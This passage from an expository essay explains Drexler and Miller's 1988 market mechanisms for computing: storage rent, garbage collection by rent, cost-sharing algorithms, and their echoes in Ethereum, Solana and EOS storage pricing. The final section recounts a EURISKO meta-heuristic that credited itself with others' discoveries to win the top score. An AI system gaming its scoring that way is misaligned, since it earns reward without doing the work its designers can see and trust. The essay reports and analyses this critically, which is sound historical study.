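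The change made it easier to choose a suitable fee, but fees still rose when many people wanted to use the network. It also doesn't prevent starvation. If a user's maximum is below the base fee, the transaction may wait forever unless the user raises it. This is workable in Ethereum because users, or software acting for them, can raise the maximum from other computers while the transaction waits.

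Amazon made a similar change. In 2009 it began to sell time on spare computers in its data centres to the highest bidders, at prices that could change every five minutes. *The Rise of RaaS* described this as an early sign of a market in which customers' software agents would buy and sell processor time and memory by the second. In 2017 Amazon replaced the bidding with prices that it sets itself and changes more gradually. A customer can still name a maximum price, much like a fixed bid in the 1988 auction, but no longer has to outbid anyone.

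## Paying rent for storage

An object that loses its storage may lose everything it contains, while a program that loses an auction for processor time can win the next one a moment later. A market for storage therefore needs a way to determine when to take space back as well as who gets it. Drexler and Miller proposed that owners of storage space, whom they called landlords, rent it out by auction. An object would stay as long as somebody paid its rent.

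### The rental auction

A landlord's auction house keeps two lists. The bid list contains objects' requests for space, each with the amount requested and the rent offered. The drop list contains the blocks that tenants already occupy, each with the rent at which the tenant would give it up.

The example in *Incentive Engineering* is a computer with 10 megabytes of memory, which the landlord rents out in units of 1 kilobyte. No single request may exceed 1% of the total, or 100 kilobytes. Suppose that 230 kilobytes are free and four objects want space. (The bids are invented.)

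| Object | Kilobytes wanted | Rent offered per kilobyte per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 9 | Gets the space, leaving 130 |
| B | 80 | 8 | Gets the space, leaving 50 |
| C | 90 | 6 | Does not fit, and sets the rent |
| D | 40 | 5 | Waits |

The auction house accepts bids from highest to lowest and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. That bid becomes the rent for every tenant on the machine, so A and B pay 6 although they offered more. D's request would fit into the remaining 50 kilobytes, but the house does not skip ahead to it, because a stream of small requests could then keep C out indefinitely.

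In this case 0.5% of the memory stays empty. As long as the requests add up to more than the available space, less than 1% stays empty, because each request is for at most 100 kilobytes and the house stops only when a request doesn't fit in what is left. An object that needs more than 100 kilobytes has to bid for several blocks.

Suppose a new object, E, offers 7 for 90 kilobytes. The house has 50 free and needs 40 more. The tenant with the lowest price on the drop list is F, which holds 60 kilobytes and would leave if the rent reached 6.5. The house asks F to leave or name a higher price. If F leaves, it gets back its unused rent, E moves in, and the rent stays at 6. If F raises its price to 7.5 and no other tenant would leave at a rent below 7, E goes to the top of the bid list and the rent rises to 7 for everyone, including F.

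Tenants pay in advance, so a program cannot fill the memory and leave without paying. The rent may change after they pay, which changes how long the payment lasts. A tenant that has paid 600 units for 100 kilobytes can stay for an hour at 6 units per kilobyte per hour, or for half an hour if the rent doubles. Landlords can also offer longer leases, or give notice before the rent is due so that tenants have time to find the money.

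An imaginary tenant called the free memory sponge takes any memory nobody else wants, at a rent of zero. Drexler and Miller did not expect the sponge to get any. At a low enough rent, programs would store old results in case they needed them again, and sellers paid per use of their software would put copies on the machine.

### Rent as garbage collection

A frequently used consultant can pay its rent from the fees it charges for its work. If clients rarely use a consultant but want it to stay available, it charges them a retainer fee, a regular payment that keeps it in storage. *Incentive Engineering* gives the example of an object containing plans for the next asteroid impact. The object may be very valuable even if nobody has ever used it. An object with no users and no clients has no income, so it eventually runs out of money and the landlord evicts it. Drexler and Miller called this method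 of garbage collection the market sweep. It requires each consultant to be able to identify its clients, whereas an ordinary reference leads only from the client to the consultant.

The method can also clear a ring of useless objects on different companies' machines, which ordinary garbage collection leaves in place. Suppose company A's object refers to B's, B's refers to C's, and C's refers back to A's. Each company knows only that another company's object refers to its own. To find out that nobody outside the ring needs the objects, the companies would have to combine what they know and trust each other to report it honestly.

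In 1997, Umesh Maheshwari and Barbara Liskov published a method that traces references backwards from machine to machine without moving the objects. It still relies on every machine to report its references correctly.

Suppose that, under the market sweep, each of the three objects has 10 cents and their rents are 1, 2 and 3 cents a day. The objects can pay each other retainers, but this only moves money around the ring. The landlords take out 6 cents a day and no new money comes in, so the 30 cents can last five days at most. Once a landlord evicts one object, the consultant it was paying loses its only client and will be evicted too. The sweep doesn't require any company to look inside another's machine or believe its reports. If the engineer's drawing program still used one of the three objects, it could keep the whole ring in storage for 6 cents a day.

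Charging rent removes objects that nobody will pay for, even if someone could still use them. A rich owner can keep useless objects for years, and a user who runs out of money can lose useful ones. Drexler and Miller accepted this and wanted to guarantee storage only for computations supported by a "well-funded object", which would usually be a person's account, and only for as long as that person was willing to pay.

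### Strong, weak and threshold pointers

Programmers call a reference to another object a pointer, and some languages of the 1980s already had two kinds. A strong pointer keeps the other object in storage, however much space it takes up. A weak pointer gives access to the object while it exists but doesn't keep it in storage. In a system with rents, a client with a strong pointer has to pay whatever its consultant, the object it points to, needs to stay in storage, while a client with a weak pointer pays nothing.

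Drexler and Miller added the threshold pointer, with which a client pays for a consultant up to some limit. The limits of several clients add up, so if three clients are willing to pay 5, 4 and 3 cents a day for the steel database, it can stay in storage as long as its rent is no more than 12 cents a day. At 13 cents it has to go, even though all three are still willing to pay up to their limits. This assumes that each client really pays up to its limit, when it might instead leave the bill to the other two.

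A careful program would rarely hold a strong pointer to anything whose cost it could not predict, so it would have to cope with losing a consultant. Drexler and Miller thought this was reasonable, since many programs could already handle a broken connection or a file that wouldn't open.

### Finding the money in time

The market sweep must never evict an object that a well-funded object can reach through an unbroken chain of strong pointers. It is difficult to get money down that chain before the rent is due. If every object asked its clients for money only when a bill arrived, and they asked their own clients in turn, the system would fill up with requests. If every object instead kept enough cash for the worst case, there would be no limit to how much it might need, and useless objects could pay rent from their savings almost indefinitely. Drexler and Miller used three algorithms to try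 to limit messages to about one per pointer in each rent period and keep cash reserves in a fixed proportion to an object's expenses.

The first is the retainer-fee algorithm, which handles ordinary billing. When the steel database has to pay rent, it compares its balance with its required reserve. If it has 20 cents and should have 50, it requests 30 from its clients, with each client's share depending on its expected use of the database. Suppose the shares are 15, 10 and 5 cents, and the second client doesn't pay. The database then bills the other two for the missing 10 cents in the same proportion as before, 7.5 and 2.5 cents. Each round removes at least one client that failed to pay, so with three clients there are at most three rounds.

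Each bill also includes a small charge for sending it, so older objects can save money by paying rent for longer periods. Garbage collectors of the time already checked new objects more often than old ones, because most objects that become useless do so soon after a program creates them.

If the retainers are not enough, the alert algorithm begins. The object sends an urgent request to all its clients, and any client that cannot pay passes the request on to its own clients until it reaches one that can. Each alert has an identifier, and an object refuses any alert it has already seen. In the useless ring, an alert goes round once and returns to the object that sent it, which refuses it. The refusal travels back round the ring, and the landlord evicts the object.

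A client that can pay sends the money back down the chain. Since several clients may pay the same alert, the objects also exchange messages to cancel requests, return surplus payments and confirm that the money has arrived. An alert is a request for a little more than the rent, to cover the cost of passing it on. Drexler and Miller compared the reserve for this purpose to a quarter kept for an emergency phone call, when the caller should also ask for another quarter.

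The main weakness Drexler and Miller admitted is that alerts can be too slow. Suppose that a message takes 20 milliseconds to pass between objects and the landlord gives one second's notice. If the nearest solvent object is 30 steps away, the alert takes 600 milliseconds to reach it and the money takes another 600 to come back. The landlord evicts the object after one second, although its user was able and willing to pay. Since an object can handle only one alert at a time, the real delay may be longer. The guarantee therefore holds only if alerts take negligible time compared with a rent period, and they left open how to tell when that is true.

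Drexler and Miller also suggested that objects might gamble to avoid sending alerts. In their example, whose numbers they called absurd, an object has 50 dollars, receives an alert for 100, and would have to spend 10 on messages to its clients. Paying in the ordinary way costs 110 dollars. If the object first bets its 50 dollars at even odds and wins, it has the full 100, so the alert costs it only the 50 it started with. If it loses, the total is 160, which makes the average 105. A less risky option is for copies of the same program to pool their cash. They have no reason to exploit each other, because the market selects the program they share.

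### Estimates that grow around a ring

Better reserves would make alerts less common. Each object could request its last period's expenses plus a safety margin, say one and a half times what it spent. This rule fails when objects refer to each other in a ring, because one object's reserve becomes the next one's expense.

Suppose that three objects in a ring each pay 2 cents in rent, and that one of them also has an outside client that pays half its fee. A request that passes through all three objects grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. The outside client pays half, so the request that continues around the ring is still about 1.7 times the original. After ten trips it would be almost 190 times the original, though the rent hasn't changed.

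The base-demand algorithm avoids this by sending cost estimates separately from requests for money and adding no margin to them. Each object reports its own rent plus the estimates it has received from its consultants, and divides the total among its clients. In this ring the rents add up to 6 cents and half the total returns with each trip, so the total, T, settles where

T = 6 + T/2,

which gives 12 cents. The outside client's half is 6 cents, exactly the rent of the three objects. But the estimate takes time to settle. It gives the client's share as 3 cents after the first trip, 4.5 after the second and 5.25 after the third, so the objects may run short and have to send alerts in the meantime.

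Rings can also make a consultant look more expensive than it is. If the outside client in the example paid only a tenth of the fee, the total would settle at 60 cents, because nine-tenths of it would keep circulating within the ring. A new client might treat this as the cost of keeping the ring and go elsewhere, although it would never have to pay more than the 6 cents of actual rent. The objects could correct the figure if they could detect the ring, but that would require revealing which objects use which. Drexler and Miller didn't know the minimum that the objects would have to reveal.

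Drexler and Miller also pointed out that a consultant can gain by understating its costs. If the steel database costs 6 cents a day to keep but reports 3, it may attract clients from a competitor that reports its costs accurately. By the time the real bills arrive, those clients may have built their work around the database and find it expensive to switch. Drexler and Miller compared this to a contractor who wins a job with a low estimate and charges for the overruns later. They suggested that a better algorithm would reward accurate estimates, but did not design one. Meanwhile, objects would use standard billing code supplied by the programming environment and trust other objects that used the same code.

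### Large objects and archives

This scheme has far more overhead than ordinary garbage collection. Drexler and Miller would not have used it for the small two-part records that programs in the language Lisp build their data from. Each record takes up only a few bytes, so a list of its clients and their payments could easily need more memory than the record itself. A whole Lisp system might instead rent its memory from a landlord and use an ordinary garbage collector inside. The scheme makes most sense for large, long-lived objects whose owners don't trust each other.

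Large objects are also more likely to have other storage they can move to. Rents differ between types of storage, so an object that clients use constantly might pay for fast memory, while one that they use once a month might move to a disk. *Incentive Engineering* treats this as a choice of business location. It also suggests that an object that can't pay its rent might move to an archive that charges a fixed admission fee.

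Archiving an object instead of deleting it makes most of the admitted failures less serious. If an alert arrives 200 milliseconds too late and the landlord has already deleted the steel database, every program that relied on it can no longer use it. If the landlord has archived the database, those programs have to wait for it to return, and somebody pays for the retrieval.

But a fixed entry price has to cover storage with no end date. If the first year costs 10 cents and storage gets 20% cheaper every year, the total is 10 + 8 + 6.4 + …, or 50 cents. If storage stopped getting cheaper, no fixed price would be enough unless the archive could invest the money and pay its costs from the returns.

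### Ethereum, where users pay once

Ethereum charges for new data much as such an archive does. Its state is the current record of everyone's balances, programs and program data. Users pay a fee when they add to it, and every computer that holds the full state must then store the addition. Ng and Pérez (2025), in *The Future of Ethereum's State*, found that about 80% of the state had gone untouched for more than a year. According to *Hyper-scaling state by creating new forms of state*, the state grows by about 100 gigabytes a year. This is what one would expect from the 1988 argument when the people who add data don't pay to keep it stored.

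In 2018 and 2019, Ethereum developers including Vitalik Buterin and Alexey Akhunov worked on proposals for state rent, which never took effect. In a typical version, each program on the network would pay for its storage by the byte and by the block. If its money ran out, the network would remove its data and keep a short fingerprint, so that anyone with a copy could later restore it. But thousands of people may have balances in a single program, and it wasn't clear who should pay its rent. Someone could increase the bill on purpose by sending tiny amounts to many new addresses. The 1988 design also faced the question of who should pay when several clients shared a consultant.

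Later plans for state expiry would have removed data after it had gone unused for long enough, instead of charging rent. To restore the data, a user would have to supply a cryptographic proof of what it had been. But *Hyper-scaling state by creating new forms of state* reports that a decade of such designs ran into the same obstacle. A user creating an account would have to prove that none had existed at that address in any earlier year. Otherwise, a new account could replace an expired one. Existing programs make the problem harder because they store balances in locations that don't show when an account began.

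*State Expiry* discusses what would happen once the data was gone. Suppose someone sends ether and a second currency to an account that has been inactive for years. The transaction fails because the account has expired. The sender finds a proof and restores the account, then discovers that its record in the second currency has expired too. Someone would also have to keep the old data and supply the proofs. Commercial services could do this but might refuse to serve certain users, and volunteers might lose interest. *State Expiry* favors paying network participants to store parts of the data, though nobody has worked out the details, and says the network must never allow permanent loss. Its reasoning supports Drexler and Miller's preference for archiving data over deleting it, but also means that someone has to pay the archive.

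By late 2026 Ethereum neither charged rent for stored data nor let it expire, but its developers were preparing to raise the price of creating data. *EIP-8037*, an Ethereum improvement proposal by Silva, Dietrichs and colleagues, sets a charge for each new byte. An early version would have made it ten times as expensive to install a program, to limit the growth of stored data to about 60 gigabytes a year. In November 2026 the developers decided to include the proposal without further changes in the network's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). They had not yet set a date for the main network.

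Under this proposal, developers choose the price. *EIP-8075*, a draft by Elowsson, D'Amato and Silva (2025), would let the price rise and fall with demand so that the state grows by 250 megabytes a day. This is closer to the 1988 auction, but users would still pay only once.

*EIP8188* comes closer to rent. It would charge more for changing data that nobody had changed for about a year, so anyone who wanted to avoid the higher charge would have to pay for a small change now and then. The network would keep all the data, and reading it would cost the same as before. In a test on about a year of past transactions, moving old data to a separate file reduced the main database for Ethereum's state tree from 148 to 33 gigabytes. About 80% of the moved data stayed unused throughout the test and could be kept on slower, cheaper disks. This is good evidence for the 1988 idea that objects should move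 to storage that suits how often people use them.

*EIP8188* estimates that someone could make every account look recently used for about 2 million dollars every six months, and treats this as a possible attack. In the 1988 design, that person would pay the landlords full market rent for the space. On Ethereum, the fee covers making the change but not storing the data on the network's computers afterward.

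The proposal will probably have to wait. *How Hegotá can influence the state roadmap*, an opinion piece by CPerezz and a co-author, recommends postponing it until Ethereum has replaced the data structure that holds its state. Researchers have also turned to new, more limited kinds of storage. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the roadmap published in July 2026 moved these to earlier upgrades and delayed the final redesign of the existing state.

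One option in *Hyper-scaling state by creating new forms of state* is cheap storage that the network empties every month, which would suit auctions and votes. Users could restore an expired balance with a proof, and the network would permanently keep one bit per record so that nobody could restore it twice. Such storage resembles a short lease with no right to renew. Programmers would choose it when writing a program, so the terms for existing programs would not change.

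### Solana, where rent became a deposit

Solana, another blockchain, included rent in its original design. An account paid for its storage about every two days, and the network deleted it when its balance reached zero. But an account that held at least two years' rent didn't have to pay. From 2022 the network required new accounts to hold this amount, and it later stopped collecting rent. The required balance is now a deposit, which the owner gets back by closing the account.

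The original rate was 3,480 lamports per byte per year, where a lamport is a billionth of a SOL, Solana's currency. An account that holds a balance in some other currency usually takes 165 bytes, and the network adds 128 for its own records. The deposit is therefore

(165 + 128) × 3,480 × 2 = 2,039,280 lamports,

or about 0.002 SOL. If the owner could earn 5% a year on that money elsewhere, tying it up costs about 0.0001 SOL a year, which is a tenth of the original rent.

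Solana's early system was close to a test of charging rent in advance and evicting accounts that ran out, though the network fixed the rate instead of auctioning the space. The exemption let anyone with two years' rent avoid both the charges and the risk of eviction. The move to deposits suggests that developers and users preferred a predictable one-time cost to the risk of losing an account, much as Drexler and Miller expected careful programs to avoid consultants with unpredictable costs.

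A deposit gives owners a reason to delete data they no longer need, but only if they remember the account and think the refund is worth the trouble. If an owner loses the password, the deposit never runs down, so the data stays. The useless ring of three objects would go bankrupt under the original rent, but it could now stay on Solana forever.

Refunds can also attract people who have no use for the storage. Ethereum used to give back part of a transaction's fee to users who deleted data. Some people stored junk when fees were low and deleted it when fees were high, using the refund to pay for other work. Ethereum reduced the refunds in 2021. Solana avoids this by returning the same amount of currency that the owner deposited.

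### EOS, where people bought memory to resell it

The blockchain EOS started in June 2018 with 64 gigabytes of memory for sale. Buyers paid once and could keep the memory until they chose to sell it back. Each purchase and sale carried a 0.5% fee. A program on the network set the price using a formula that raised it as less memory remained. When half was left, the price was about four times the starting price, and when a quarter was left, about sixteen times.

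Speculators soon bought large amounts of memory. The price rose from about 0.02 EOS per kilobyte to about 0.9 in little more than a month, and much of the memory people had bought contained no data. The price became a poor guide to what storage was worth to programs, and new accounts became expensive because each one needed a few kilobytes.

The early months of EOS suggest that letting people own and trade memory isn't enough to put it to good use, at least when they can hold it at no cost. On EOS, a speculator who kept 100 kilobytes empty got richer as the price rose. Under the 1988 rental auction, he would have to pay the current rent in every period and would lose money faster as the rent rose. Rent wouldn't prevent all speculation, since a tenant might take a long lease and sublet the space, but it would make hoarding expensive. Speculation in digital currencies was also common in the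 summer of 2018, so the rules of the memory market may not fully explain the hoarding.

Drexler and Miller had assumed that high prices would lead owners to add more storage. On EOS, the supply could grow only if the network's elected operators agreed. That July the operators decided to add 1 kilobyte with every block, or 2 kilobytes a second. This would nearly double the total in a year, and the price fell.

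## Sharing the cost of a program that many use

Suppose three programs use the steel database and its rent is due. All three would be worse off without it, but each would do best if the other two paid. Economists call this the public-goods problem. Drexler and Miller expected competition to make it worse, because a program that pays for a service its competitor uses for free has higher costs and loses customers.

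The simplest rule is to divide the rent equally. In an example from *Incentive Engineering*, the rent is 30 dollars and three clients pay 10 each. Two of them then start sending their requests through a go-between. The consultant now has two clients and charges each 15 dollars. The pair using the go-between split its bill and pay 7.50 each, while the third client pays 15. If the third client joins them, all three pay 10 again, plus the cost of running the go-between. The consultant could stop this only by forbidding programs to act for one another, which would also rule out business agents.

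### Why asking about use is not enough

Drexler and Miller proposed treating the retainer fee as an investment. The clients pay the rent now, and the consultant later repays them from a surcharge on each use. To set the surcharge, the consultant needs an estimate of future use. The clients can best provide one, but they may gain from giving a false one.

Suppose that three clients pay 10 dollars each and share the surcharges equally. They will use the consultant 20, 5 and 5 times. If they all say so, the surcharge is 30/30, or 1 dollar. The heavy user pays 10 + 20 and gets 10 back, for a net cost of 20, and each light user has a net cost of 5. (The figures are invented.)

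If the consultant adds up the reports, the heavy user can lower the surcharge to 50 cents and its own net cost to 15 by claiming 50 uses instead of 20. A light user gains by underreporting. If it claims no uses, the surcharge rises to 1.20 and its net cost falls from 5 to 4. Averaging the reports has the same problem, since the average is the total divided by the number of clients. The median is harder to move, but it discards information. The median of 20, 5 and 5 is 5, whatever the heavy user reports.

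Drexler and Miller also considered letting clients bid to pay the whole rent and choosing the one that asks for the smallest surcharge. But each client would then benefit from appearing to be a heavy user, because the others would predict many surcharges and bid low.

### The dividend algorithm

In the dividend algorithm, a client that reports more uses also has to pay more now. One round works as follows:

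1. Each client reports N, the number of times it expects to use the consultant.
2. The consultant adds the reports to get a total, T. If it needs a fee F, it asks each client for F × N/T. If a client pays only part of this, the consultant reduces that client's report in proportion.
3. Anyone who later uses the consultant pays a surcharge of F/T, whether or not they paid a retainer.
4. Each client that paid receives a fraction N/T of every surcharge, as a dividend.

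Suppose that a client will really use the consultant n times, and that everyone together, including this client, will use it U times. The client first pays FN/T. Its own uses cost it nF/T in surcharges. It receives FN/T² from each of the U uses, including its own. Its expected net cost is therefore

FN/T + nF/T − UFN/T² = (F/T)[n + N(1 − U/T)].

Later rounds add their own dividends without changing these, so a client can consider each round separately.

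Drexler and Miller illustrated this with an example in which the fee is 10. One client will use the consultant five times, and the other clients, who report their use correctly, will use it five times in total.

| Client's report | Pays now | Surcharges on its own uses | Dividends received | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 7.14 | 4.08 | 5.92 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
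| 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 4.44 | 5.56 |

The client does best by reporting five. Reporting fewer saves money now but raises the surcharge and reduces the client's share of the dividends. Reporting more lowers the surcharge but makes the client pay for more than its share of the uses. A client that reports zero to avoid paying ends up paying the whole cost, because the surcharges on its five uses add up to 10.

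When the reports add up to the correct total, T equals U and the client's net cost is Fn/U, its proportional share. The algorithm also removes any gain from using a go-between. For a given T, the net cost is the sum of a term proportional to n and a term proportional to N, so two clients that combine their uses and reports pay the same total as they would separately.

According to Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, proportional division is the only rule for simple cost-sharing problems that meets conditions much like immunity to both merging and splitting. They also proved that in a broader class of problems, where any group of players may have its own value, no rule that treats players alike is immune to both. The dividend algorithm avoids this difficulty because it measures every client by a single quantity, the number of uses. Moulin (2008), in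 *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, found a similar result for queues. Serving short jobs first rewards users for splitting their jobs, and serving long jobs first rewards them for merging. A lottery with odds proportional to job size rewards neither, as long as users care only about their average wait.

### How strong the incentive is

Let M be the total that the other clients report and m the number of times that others will really use the consultant. The report that minimises the client's net cost is

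M(2n + m − M)/(M + m).

If M equals m, this is n. Telling the truth is therefore the best reply when the others tell the truth, so honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium. Telling the truth is still the best reply if some of the others are inaccurate, as long as their total is right. But honest reporting under the dividend algorithm is not a dominant strategy, which is one that is best whatever the others do. In this respect it is weaker than honest bidding in a single second-price auction, which is a dominant strategy.

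The next table shows how errors in the other clients' reports change one client's best report. The fee is again 10, and there are ten uses in all.

| Client's true uses | Others' true uses | Others' reports | Client's best report | Net cost if honest | Net cost with best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2.6 | 1.88 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.94 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 5.7 | 7.90 | 7.75 |
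| 8 | 2 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.93 | 7.92 |

When other clients report too little, each dollar of retainer returns more than a dollar. A small client hardly affects the surcharge, so it should report more and invest more. A large client strongly affects the surcharge and collects most of it, so it gains more by reporting less to keep the surcharge high. When the others report too much, both should do the reverse.

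The gains from lying in these cases are small, at most 15 cents on a bill of nearly 8 dollars. In addition, the net cost of an honest client works out to

(Fn/U)[1 − (1 − U/T)²],

which can never be more than its proportional share, Fn/U. Any other report would cost more than this share if the others turned out to be truthful. So honesty is always the safest report, even when it isn't the cheapest. Drexler and Miller reached part of this result by noting that the clients' net costs always add up to the fee, so whatever inaccurate clients lose, accurate ones gain.

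They also thought that a client would rarely know enough to find a profitable lie, because it sees only its own report and bill. This protection is weaker if the fee is public. A client that reports 5 and is billed a quarter of the fee can work out that the others reported 15 in total. It would still have to guess how much the others will actually use the consultant.

The analysis assumes that the surcharge doesn't affect how often anyone uses the consultant. This assumption matters most when the other clients report zero. If one client then reports 0.1, the surcharge is 100 dollars, and five uses by others would earn that client a profit of 490 dollars. Under the formula, the client should report as little as possible above zero, but in practice users would switch to a competitor or another copy of the program. Drexler and Miller suggested that a consultant expecting new customers could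 also invest in itself, which would keep the total of the reports above zero.

Small users may not take part. If a client expects to make one of the ten uses, an honest report costs it 1 dollar on average and staying out costs 1.11 dollars, so it will stay out if handling the retainer costs more than 11 cents. The clients that remain earn a small profit, which helps cover their handling costs. Drexler and Miller acknowledged that a full analysis would probably be complex. The algorithm also depends on clients trusting the consultant to pay the dividends, since they cannot inspect its accounts.

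### Why dividends have to fade

In this simple form, the surcharge grows forever. Suppose the rent is 10 dollars a day and two clients each use the consultant five times a day. If each reports 50 future uses, every day's rent adds 10/100 dollars, or 10 cents, to the surcharge. It reaches 1 dollar after ten days and 10 dollars after a hundred. Reporting 50 also isn't truthful if the clients expect to keep using the consultant indefinitely, because the true number has no limit.

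Drexler and Miller's solution was to shrink all the dividend accounts as time passes. If L is the time since the last collection and W is a chosen rate, the consultant multiplies each account by e^(−WL) before adding the new dividends. Suppose it shrinks the accounts by 10% a day, which corresponds to a W of about 0.105. A use today counts fully, one tomorrow counts as 0.9, the next day as 0.81, and so on. Five uses a day then add up to

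5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50,

so 50 is now the correct report. The surcharge, s, settles where

s = 0.9s + 0.10,

which gives 1 dollar. Ten uses a day at 1 dollar each bring in 10 dollars, which is exactly the rent. The earlier analysis still holds, with weighted uses in place of a simple count.

W determines how far ahead clients have to look. Drexler and Miller left open how to choose it, but suggested adjusting it until the reports add up to about 1, so that each client in effect estimates the chance of a use within a limited period. They also left open what a client should report about a new consultant it has never used.

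Shrinking the accounts leaves the consultant with many tiny debts to former clients. Once an account is very small, the consultant could stop shrinking it and instead delete it with a 10% chance each day. This keeps the average payout the same and eventually removes the account.

The reports can be used to forecast demand as well as to bill. A total of 100 at 10% a day implies about ten uses a day. If the stress-analysis program receives such reports and queries the steel database once per job, it can send the database a forecast of ten queries a day. Forecasts of rising demand could spread through a network this way before the demand arrives. But programs that refer to each other in a ring might pass the same forecast around and inflate it, and Drexler and Miller had no general rule to prevent this.

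### Other ways to pay for shared goods

Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) proved that people can be induced to reveal what a public good is worth to them, which economists before 1970 generally thought would never happen (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). In the simplest version of their method, each person reports a value, and the project goes ahead if the values add up to more than its cost. Each person then pays the cost minus the total of everyone else's reports. *Incentive Engineering* does not cite Clarke or Groves.

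Suppose keeping a consultant costs 30 dollars and three clients value it at 16, 12 and 7 dollars. The table compares the Clarke–Groves payments with the net costs under the dividend algorithm, assuming every use is worth 1 dollar.

| Client | Value | Clarke–Groves payment | Net cost under the dividend algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 11 | 13.71 |
| B | 12 | 7 | 10.29 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 6.00 |
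| Total | 35 | 20 | 30.00 |

Under Clarke–Groves, A's report affects whether the consultant stays but not what A pays. A wants the consultant to stay if it is worth more than 11 dollars to A, and reporting the true value produces that decision, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy. The payments, however, are 10 dollars short of the rent. This version always collects too little when the values add up to more than the cost, because each person pays their reported value minus the whole surplus. Other versions of the method can collect too much.

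In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget. Under their method, honesty is the best strategy only on average and when the others are honest too, and some people would prefer not to take part. The dividend algorithm is a similar compromise. It raises the full fee whenever the clients pay what it charges them, but honesty is a client's best strategy only when the others are honest. Clients can choose not to take part.

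The dividend algorithm is weaker in this comparison because it accounts for how often clients will use a program but not how much they value it. Suppose C's 7 dollars come from 70 uses worth 10 cents each. With 98 total uses, the surcharge would be about 31 cents per use, so C leaves. The surcharge then rises to 30/28, or about 1.07 dollars, and A and B leave too. The landlord therefore evicts a program that was worth 35 dollars to its users and cost 30 dollars to keep.

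Drexler and Miller expected the dividend algorithm to outlast most of their other defaults, but nobody seems to have used or analyzed it since. Other researchers applied methods like those of Clarke and Groves to the problem. Pick and Whinston (1989), in *A Computer Charging Mechanism for Revealing User Preferences within a Large Organization*, designed charges that would lead users to tell an administrator what a computer configuration was worth to them.

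Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu (2012), in *How to Price Shared Optimizations in the Cloud*, came closest to the 1988 problem. They asked who should pay for an index that speeds up many people's searches of a shared dataset, such as a simulation of the universe that several astronomers study. They start with a known method that divides the cost equally among the bidders, drops anyone who bid less than the resulting price, and repeats until nobody else drops out. Under this method, each user does best by bidding honestly, whatever the others bid, and the provider always recovers its cost.

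This method can also reject something worth more than it costs. If A, B and C have values of 16, 12 and 7 and the cost is 30, the first price is 10 each and C drops out. The price then rises to 15 each, so B drops out, and A won't pay 30 alone. No method can guarantee honest bids, full cost recovery and the best decision together, and Upadhyaya and colleagues gave up the guarantee of the best decision. They extended the method to users who come and go, and who might lie about when they need the index or pose as several people.

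In their experiments, these methods produced up to three times as much total benefit as an earlier method that spread the cost of an index over later searches. The earlier method resembles the dividend algorithm's surcharge, but the provider had to pay for the index up front and might never recover the money. Under the dividend algorithm, the clients advance the money and take that risk.

The consultant could also check clients' forecasts by counting how often each client uses it. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (2021) studies players who share a cost over many rounds based on their own reports. It calculates the smallest penalties that make honesty an equilibrium and the smallest that make it a dominant strategy. Similar penalties might strengthen the 1988 algorithm, but a consultant would have to allow for honest mistakes, because a client can report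 its expected use truthfully and still need the database more or less often than it forecast.

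## Money that programs cannot create

Rents, auctions and shared fees work only if money is scarce. A program that could add to its own balance would never lose an auction or face eviction. Miller and Drexler had seen something similar in EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s whose parts competed for points.

### A rule that credited itself

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat designed EURISKO to make discoveries by revising its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics applied to a specific subject, such as war games or chip design. Others, called meta-heuristics, made new heuristics out of old ones and evaluated the results. Each heuristic had a score for "interestingness", and those with higher scores got more processor time.

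Lenat's earlier program, AM, started with basic ideas from set theory and arrived at whole numbers, multiplication and primes, although people have disputed in what sense it discovered them. AM's meta-heuristics never changed, but EURISKO's could also revise and evaluate each other, so the system could improve its search methods as well.

During one EURISKO run, a meta-heuristic got the highest possible score without discovering anything, because it listed itself as a creator of whatever heuristics the others found interesting and was given credit for them. In long runs, EURISKO also kept getting stuck in new kinds of infinite loops. Lenat adjusted the meta-heuristics by hand and put some of them on a protected level where the others could not change them.

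In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler called such heuristics parasites. They blamed the scoring system, in which a meta-heuristic could create a claim on processor time out of nothing by declaring something valuable. Lenat's protection would be complete only if it covered every heuristic that assigned scores, and then a large part of the system could never improve. Forbidding heuristics to reward themselves wouldn't be enough, since two of them could reward each other. Miller and Drexler also expected kickbacks, because a heuristic would gain by passing some of its resources back to a judge that always rated it highly, giving that judge's ratings more weight.

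### Why a closed circle runs out of money

The 1988 proposal's remedy was a conserved currency, which ordinary objects could pass on but not create. Heuristics would use it to pay for processor time and each other's services.

Suppose two heuristics, X and Y, do nothing but reward each other. With scores, each can give the other 10 points per round, and after 100 rounds both have gained 1,000. With a conserved currency, they run out of money, as the useless ring of objects did when it had to pay rent. If they start with 50 cents between them and each pays 1 cent per round for processor time, they have nothing left after 25 rounds, whatever they pay each other.

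The same arithmetic applies to any group of programs:

money now = money at the start + payments from outside − payments to outside.

A payment between two members of a group moves money from one balance to the other and leaves the group's total unchanged. A group that starts with M, receives nothing from outside and spends at least c per round on resources can therefore last at most M/c rounds, regardless of how many members it has or how they pay one another.

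Conserving the currency makes useless programs run out of money only if they must also pay for resources. If processor time were free, two programs, X and Y, could pass the same 50 cents back and forth forever. A useless program can also survive on a useful one's income. If X earned 5 cents a round from a real customer, it could support Y indefinitely. Miller and Drexler expected competitors without such dependants to win the customer away, but conserving the currency does not ensure that there are any competitors.

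Money spent on processor time also has to return to the heuristics, or they will all run out of money. In the market version of EURISKO, a funder outside the system would pay for results, such as solving an assigned problem. Users of a heuristic would pay its costs plus a royalty, which its creators would share under an agreement made in advance, so a meta-heuristic that added its name afterwards would gain nothing.

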